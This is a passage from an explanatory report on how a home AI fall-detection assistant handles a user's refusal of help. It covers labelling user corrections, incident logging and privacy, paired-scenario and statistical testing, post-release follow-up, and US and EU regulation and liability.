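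> Tell her what danger you see, and change your view of it only when you learn something new. If she understands the danger and still says no, do as she asks. If you can't tell whether she understands, ask a different question or bring in a person she has chosen. Never press her just to get her to agree.

Anyone can read and criticise such a text, which is an advantage over a set of scores inside a training program. But two designers could agree on the phrase "understands the danger" and still disagree about whether it applies to the woman who expects her late husband home. Designers can use the panel's cases to teach the model what the words are supposed to mean, and to find where they are too vague.

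### Learning from the user's corrections

After release, an assistant could keep learning from its users' answers, like the experimental watch mentioned earlier. One research team tested this with a watch on one wrist and a phone on the opposite hip. Sixteen students had supplied the original training data by falling onto an air mattress. Ten students then wore the system at home and marked its alarms as right or wrong, and the team retrained the detector on their answers.

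Eight people aged 60 to 92 later tried the detector for three hours a day. The four with the original version had between 15 and 21 false alarms a day, and the four with the retrained one had between two and four. That is a large improvement, though at the same rate a 12-hour day would still bring 8 to 16 false alarms. The trial gives little evidence of how many real falls the retrained detector would miss, because only four older people used each version and the only close calls the team reports among them were three near-falls by one person.

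Adding more data didn't always help. When the training data also included all the ordinary movement recorded at home, the detector missed 46% of falls in testing, because the data then contained far more ordinary movement than falls. A home assistant would have the same problem, since nearly everything it records is uneventful.

Unlike the students, the woman who lies on her kitchen floor and says "Nothing's happened. I'm in bed" does not know whether she has fallen. A system that used her answer as a label would record a real fall as a false alarm. If her detector catches 1.6 falls a year, one such answer would mislabel more than half of a year's detected falls. Retraining on that label would then make the detector less likely to respond to the way she falls. The error would be worst for people with cognitive impairment, who already face the highest risk of lying on the floor for a long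 time after a fall.

The assistant should therefore store what she said separately from what happened. It can always record "she says she didn't fall", but it should record "she didn't fall" only with other evidence, such as a floor sensor that shows her standing, or her own account the next day if she is clearer by then. Until it has that evidence, the assistant should mark the event as unknown and leave it out of retraining. "I fell, but I don't want help" needs its own label because it confirms that the alarm was correct, even though she refuses the ambulance.

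## Auditing the system and assigning responsibility

If the assistant accepts the woman's refusal and her neighbour finds her unconscious at eight in the morning, her family will ask whether it should have called for help anyway. If it calls an ambulance and the crew finds her well and furious, she will ask why it ignored her. Answering either question requires a record of what the assistant heard and did.

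### What the log must hold

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) examines an invented case. Rose, an older woman, slips off a chair while reaching into a kitchen cupboard. Her robot raises no alarm, and a neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. The robot's log has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera was producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. A cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would also have failed because it used the same hub.

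If the log had recorded only falls, the investigators couldn't have told whether a sensor was broken or no one had fallen. An assistant's log therefore needs to show which sensors were working as well as what they detected.

The same research group has drafted a standard for such a recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, list fields for sound clips, camera images, commands, spoken replies, and each decision with its reason. But nearly all of these fields are optional, and so is the robot's version number. A robot could meet the draft standard and leave a reviewer with little more than a list of times. For the woman in the kitchen, the log should hold at least this:

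| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor evidence | Drop at 02:03, body near the floor until 02:09, microphone working | Whether she fell, and whether a silent sensor was broken |
| Her exact words, with the sound | "I'm fine, don't call anyone" | Whether the software misheard her |
| The assistant's exact words | "If you hit your head, it can bleed inside" | Whether it explained the danger and asked fairly |
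| Estimates after each answer | Chance of an emergency 0.10, chance she has capacity 0.6, then 0.8 | Which answer changed the assessment |
| Step taken, and the rule behind it | Accepted the refusal, agreed to ask again at 02:30 | Whether it followed its rules and her advance instruction |
| Times | Question at 02:04:02, answer at 02:04:19 | Whether she had long enough to reply |
| Versions and settings | Model, prompt, detector, contact list | Whether an update or a changed setting played a part |

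With these entries, reviewers can use why-because analysis, the method used in Rose's case. They list the events, including things that should have happened but didn't, and ask whether the outcome would have happened without each one. For example, the assistant may never have asked the woman if she had hit her head. Reviewers can rerun the logged conversation on the same model to find out what the assistant would have done if she had said yes, but not whether she would have said yes.

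A maker can also test the log by staging a refusal and checking whether outsiders can reconstruct it. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident, and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and the recorder's data.

### Recording people in their own homes

A log this detailed includes a recording of a frightened woman in her kitchen, and perhaps of her visitors. A relative who wants her in a care home could play her muddled answers to a social worker as evidence, which may be what she fears most.

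The simplest protection is to keep very little data. Winfield's draft recorder overwrites its oldest records when it is full, as aircraft and car recorders do. Aircraft typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some cars keep only 30 seconds. A home assistant could hold the last 30 seconds in memory, save them only when an alarm starts a check-in, and stop saving when it closes the case. A reviewer then wouldn't learn that the person had been confused since supper, which is a real loss, but capturing that would require recording ordinary evenings too.

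Saving only a transcript is less intrusive, but a reviewer then can't hear slurred speech or a misheard "don't", the two things they may most need to hear. *Robot Accident Investigation* therefore recommends keeping both the raw sound and the recognised text. One compromise is to encrypt the sound, delete it after about 90 days unless the person who refused help has complained or been hurt, and keep the transcript longer. Ninety days is only a suggestion, but the period must be long enough for someone to follow up the refusal.

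She should be able to play the recording and see who else has opened it. Her contacts shouldn't get access just because they are on the call list, and the limits on disclosure described earlier apply to the log as well as to phone calls. The assistant should still work if she doesn't want it to save sound, but she should know that having no recording could make a later complaint harder to prove.

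### Testing before release

#### Changing one fact at a time

Testers can find out what influences the assistant by giving it pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. In the basic version, for example, the woman might say "I'm fine, don't call anyone", and then explain clearly that she slipped and landed on her hip.

| What changes | What should change in response | What should stay the same |
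|---|---|---|
| Her speech is newly slurred | The estimated danger rises, and the assistant asks about weakness on one side | Slurring alone doesn't count as incapacity |
| Her speech has been slurred for years | The assistant repeats her words back more often | Both estimates and the decision |
| She takes a blood thinner | Perhaps how long it keeps checking on her | The estimate of her capacity |
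| She says she waited six hours in hospital last time | The estimate of her capacity rises | The estimated danger |
| She has a different accent | Nothing | Everything |
| Her record lists dementia | It may ask another question | The decision, if her answers are just as clear |

For slurred speech, testers should record people who have it, because software might react to a digital imitation for the wrong reasons.

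An audit published in August 2026, *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, shows how to use such pairs and what else to look for. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues gave invented cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each participant rated how well the person functioned, from 1 to 5, and then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term help from someone else, a question that Polish disability boards have to answer.

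Each case had two versions with the same facts. Some pairs differed in the order of the good and bad news, and others differed in the mood shown in the photograph. Each expert judged ten cases, and each model judged both versions of every case three times. Neither change significantly affected the experts' or the models' judgments.

More troublingly, ratings of functioning were not significantly related to decisions about support among either the experts or the models. Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, yet physicians granted support in an average of 3.7 of their ten cases and psychologists in 5.4. Interviews suggested that this was because most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models mostly defined the phrase as the physicians did, and granted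 support about as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition, but its decisions did not reflect this.

An auditor of a home assistant should check whether its decisions depend on its estimates. If the assistant becomes more confident that a person has the capacity to refuse help, and nothing else changes, it shouldn't become more likely to call emergency services. Auditors should also test the reasons a model gives against its decisions, since a model can define a term one way and then make decisions that don't fit that definition.

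The Polish study was small, so it could have missed real effects, and according to the paper, the changes to the cases may have been too subtle. The analysis also appears to compare each participant's total number of "yes" decisions with their ratings. That would show whether harsher raters grant more support, but not whether a given rater grants it to the people they rate lowest. An audit of an assistant should compare ratings with decisions case by case.

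#### Repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same input. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each case several times on a fixed version of the model, each time in a new session so that one case can't affect the next. Testers should also give the model only information that would have been available at the time. A scenario that mentions the next day's brain scan would make the test too easy.

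If the assistant calls an ambulance in five of ten runs of the same scenario, whether the woman gets one depends on chance, even if the average over all scenarios looks reasonable. Testers should therefore report how many scenarios produce mixed decisions, and designers could have the assistant ask another question in those cases.

Pairs also make it easier to detect bias. An audit might record 200 scenarios, each once in a local accent and once in a foreign one. Suppose the assistant makes the same decision in 180 pairs, calls for help only in the foreign-accent version in 16, and calls only in the local-accent version in four. If accent made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to four would occur about 1% of the time. McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues recommend for paired yes-or-no results, makes this kind of comparison.

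#### Two scores, not one

Testers should report wrongful overrides and wrongly accepted refusals separately, because overall accuracy combines them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 refusals come from people who lack capacity and need help. One assistant accepts every refusal, so it makes 50 mistakes. Another overrides 40 of the 950 refusals that should stand and accepts 10 of the 50 that shouldn't, so it also makes 50 mistakes. Both are 95% accurate, but the first leaves 50 people without the help they need, while the second leaves 10.

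Testers should then split both scores by group. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing the groups in advance and typically including age, sex, race and ethnicity. For this task, accent, disability and diagnosis matter too. If 50 of the 950 people whose refusals should stand have slurred speech, and they account for 10 of the 40 wrongful overrides, the assistant wrongly overrides 20% of them and 3.3% of everyone else. The overall rate of 4.2% would not show this difference. They should also look at people who belong to several groups, such as an 88-year-old with Parkinson's disease and a strong accent.

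Testers should also check the calibration of the assistant's estimates, especially near 55%, the break-even chance of capacity in the kitchen example. Even if those estimates are perfectly calibrated, the share of people with capacity in 100 such cases could range from about 45% to 65% by chance, so a small test can't show much. Clinicians also have to judge who has capacity, and they often disagree about these borderline cases.

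### Showing that a mistake is rare

A short test with no false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r a month, the chance of seeing none in T months is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so testers who see no false alarms in T months can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T a month. To show with that confidence that the system averages less than one false alarm a month, they need about three months without any.

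The same reasoning applies to missed emergencies. If the assistant misses 1% of them, the chance that it handles n in a row without a miss is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299. Each mistake during the test makes it longer:

| Mistakes seen | Months needed to show less than one false alarm a month | Emergencies needed to show a miss rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 473 |
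| 2 | 6.3 | 628 |

These limits are one-sided, so they bound the rate only from above. A two-sided 95% interval uses 3.7 instead of 3, which gives the upper limit of 1.2 false alarms a day for Junca and Junca's 76 quiet hours.

Testers have to fix the length of the test in advance. A team that restarts the test after each false alarm, and stops once it has gone three months without one, will eventually pass however bad its detector is.

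Three months of exposure could come from one home over three months or from 90 homes over one day. The second is quicker, but it covers only one day of each household's habits. False alarms also tend to cluster in certain homes, so an average below one a month could include a home with an alarm every day, perhaps because its owner drops heavily into a low armchair. Testers should report the worst homes as well as the average.

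Emergencies take far longer to collect. If each user falls twice a year and one fall in ten is a serious emergency, collecting 300 emergencies would take a year of data from 1,500 homes. The most important cases for this task are emergencies in which someone who lacks capacity refuses help. If these make up only a fifth of emergencies, collecting 300 of them would take a year of data from 7,500 homes, and someone would have to find out about every case. Each subgroup also needs its own large sample. For example, 30 emergencies without a miss among people with aphasia would still be consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%.

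A test with simulated users can cover 300 emergencies in an afternoon, but its results apply only to simulated users. It can show that an assistant is too unreliable to release, but showing that the assistant is reliable enough requires use in real homes, so much of the evidence has to come after release.

### After release

#### Who gets followed up

The company hears mostly about people whose refusals the assistant overrode, so a poor assistant can look good. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 refusals and overrides 100, and emergency crews find that 30 of those 100 people needed help. Of the 900 people whose refusals it accepted, 18 also needed help, but the company hears about only three of them. Based on the cases the company knows about, the assistant got help to 30 of the 33 people who needed it, or 91%. The true figure is 30 of 48, or 63%.

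The remedy is to follow up a random sample of the accepted refusals. If staff contact 300 of the 900 people, they should find about six who needed help, and multiplying by three gives the true total of 18. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and finding six would be consistent with a total from about 7 to 39. Staff must also pursue people who don't answer, since they are more likely to be in hospital or dead. To do that, staff need permission, obtained at set-up, to ask a named contact or check hospital records.

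Follow-up shows how many people needed help, but not whether calling would have saved them. A randomised trial could test this for some cases. It would be wrong to override refusals at random when people are capable of deciding for themselves. But where a panel of clinicians and older people is evenly split between ringing the neighbour and asking the person again, a company could choose randomly between the two for users who had agreed to this beforehand.

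#### Reviewing overrides and hearing appeals

People should review every override, because they will be relatively few and each is a serious step. Reviewers should judge each one from the log before they learn what the crew found. Otherwise they will tend to approve overrides that turned out well. They should also ask whether a smaller step, such as ringing Joan next door, would have been enough.

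The user should be able to appeal to a person who can, for example, correct the log, change her instructions or refund the ambulance bill. She shouldn't have to prove that she had capacity when she refused help, since the company chose to override her and holds most of the evidence. Relatives also need a way to complain when a refusal was accepted, although they may not be able to hear the recording without the user's permission.

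Staff should also collect reports of near misses, such as an alarm that sounded only because the person fell a second time, and count the people who stop using the assistant. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon explains that users may ignore a care robot or switch it off when it interrupts them too often or at bad moments, and suggests dropping or delaying interruptions unrelated to safety. If many users turn off fall detection in the month after an override, the company should count that as a harm of its policy, even if its recorded error rates improve.

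#### After each update

Months of evidence about a system can stop being valid when its model or prompt changes. Before installing a new version, the maker should rerun all the paired scenarios and compare the results by group. It can then run the new version silently in real homes, where it receives the same information as the old one but can't speak or call. McKinney and colleagues describe silent use as a stage between testing on past cases and a randomised trial. It would show where the two versions disagree, but not how people would respond to the new version's questions.

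The count of quiet months also has to start again, at least for the parts that have changed. If a supplier withdraws the old model, reviewers can no longer rerun an old case on it, so the maker should have the supplier promise to keep old versions available.

### The rules in December 2026

#### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA lists examples of software that it does not intend to regulate even if the software meets the definition of a device. The examples include apps that let a user start an emergency call, apps that let a patient or caregiver alert first responders, and questionnaires that recommend a type of healthcare facility based on a person's symptoms. In each case, a person starts the process or decides what to do with the advice. The list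 isn't exhaustive, but nothing on it resembles an assistant that calls emergency services after the user has refused help.

The FDA also has a lenient policy for low-risk "general wellness" products, which it revised in January 2026. The policy covers products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and the revision does not specifically address products that use AI (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An assistant designed to find injured people and call ambulances would be hard to describe as a wellness product.

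The FDA puts existing fall devices in different classes. One alarm that clips to clothing or a belt is in Class I, the lowest, and is exempt from review before sale. A belt that inflates an airbag during a serious fall is in Class II, and its maker must usually show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 890.3780 — Wearable Fall Injury Prevention Device*, the belt also sends fall alerts to caregivers, but the airbag is probably the main reason for its stricter class. Neither class clearly covers software that judges a refusal, so a maker would be wise to ask the FDA before selling it.

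#### European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A home assistant could fall into this group in two ways.

The first is through a list in Annex III of the Act. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, as well as systems for emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) deal with systems that raise an alert when nobody has made an emergency call. Point 5(d) covers these only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. An assistant that rings 112 and leaves that decision to the operator is therefore probably outside point 5(d).

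It is less clear whether the triage function is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services as high-risk. An assistant that asks about a blow to the head and then decides whether to call an ambulance does something similar, but it works for the household rather than an emergency service. The Commission's examples do not include a home fall detector.

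The second way is through product safety law, which makes an assistant high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of a regulated product, and if the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it. European law counts software intended to diagnose or monitor an injury as a medical device, and most such software needs outside assessment. A maker who sells a plain fall alarm may avoid this classification, but one who advertises that the assistant can recognise a brain bleed probably won't.

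The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, treats a system as having a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems meant only for convenience or user assistance don't count. A maker would find it hard to defend calling its fall alarm a convenience if it had advertised that the alarm would summon help.

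The same law postponed the main duties until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October, and it covers quality management. Auditors therefore have no official European standard for how accurate such an assistant should be.

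Once the duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging, keep the logs they control for at least six months, monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. They will have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. Providers would clearly have to report a death that followed a wrongly accepted refusal. A wrongful override might never be reported unless it injured someone or breached their fundamental rights, so companies have another reason to review overrides themselves.

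Systems already on sale when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A new language model could well count as such a change, but the Act doesn't settle this. The Omnibus makes it easier to audit for bias by letting makers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, use sensitive data such as health information for this purpose in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary.

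### Who may be liable

#### For not calling

The new EU directive on product liability, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by one of its updates. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume a defect, so deleting the log is unlikely to protect the company.

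An assistant isn't defective just because someone was hurt after refusing help. If the log shows that the person understood the danger, gave a reason and kept to their decision, the company has a good defense against a claim. Its defense is much weaker if the assistant accepted a single "okay" from someone lying on the floor and did nothing more.

American law varies by state. A bystander usually has no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who undertakes to help may have to use reasonable care. A company that sells emergency monitoring has arguably undertaken to help. Alarm contracts often limit what the customer can claim, but courts don't always enforce those limits. Courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company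 go ahead where they concerned the app's design.

#### For calling

A person whose refusal was wrongly overridden has a harder time getting compensation. She may be left with a broken lock, an ambulance bill and a son who now wants to sell her house, and Europe's product liability rules don't cover most of these. The GDPR may help, because it allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss when a company unlawfully shares personal information. She would have a stronger claim over the message to her son than over the emergency call.

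In England, section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects someone who provides care without consent if they took reasonable steps to find out whether the person had capacity, and reasonably believed that the person lacked it and that the care was in the person's best interests. Because this protection depends partly on what the carer believed, it is unclear how a court would apply it to a company whose software made the judgment with no employee involved.

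#### Several companies, one refusal

When an incident ends badly, several parties may have contributed. The device maker chose the detector and the rules, another company supplied the language model, and a monitoring centre may have taken the call and sent nobody. A relative may have changed the contact list without telling the user. The log should record the settings and the time of each handover, as well as the conversation, so that auditors can separate these causes.

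The woman shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault before anyone will answer her. The new European directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage, and leaves the liable companies to divide the cost among themselves. Winfield's draft standard has a simpler safeguard for complaints that never reach a court. Most of the standard's fields are optional, but every recorder must hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot.
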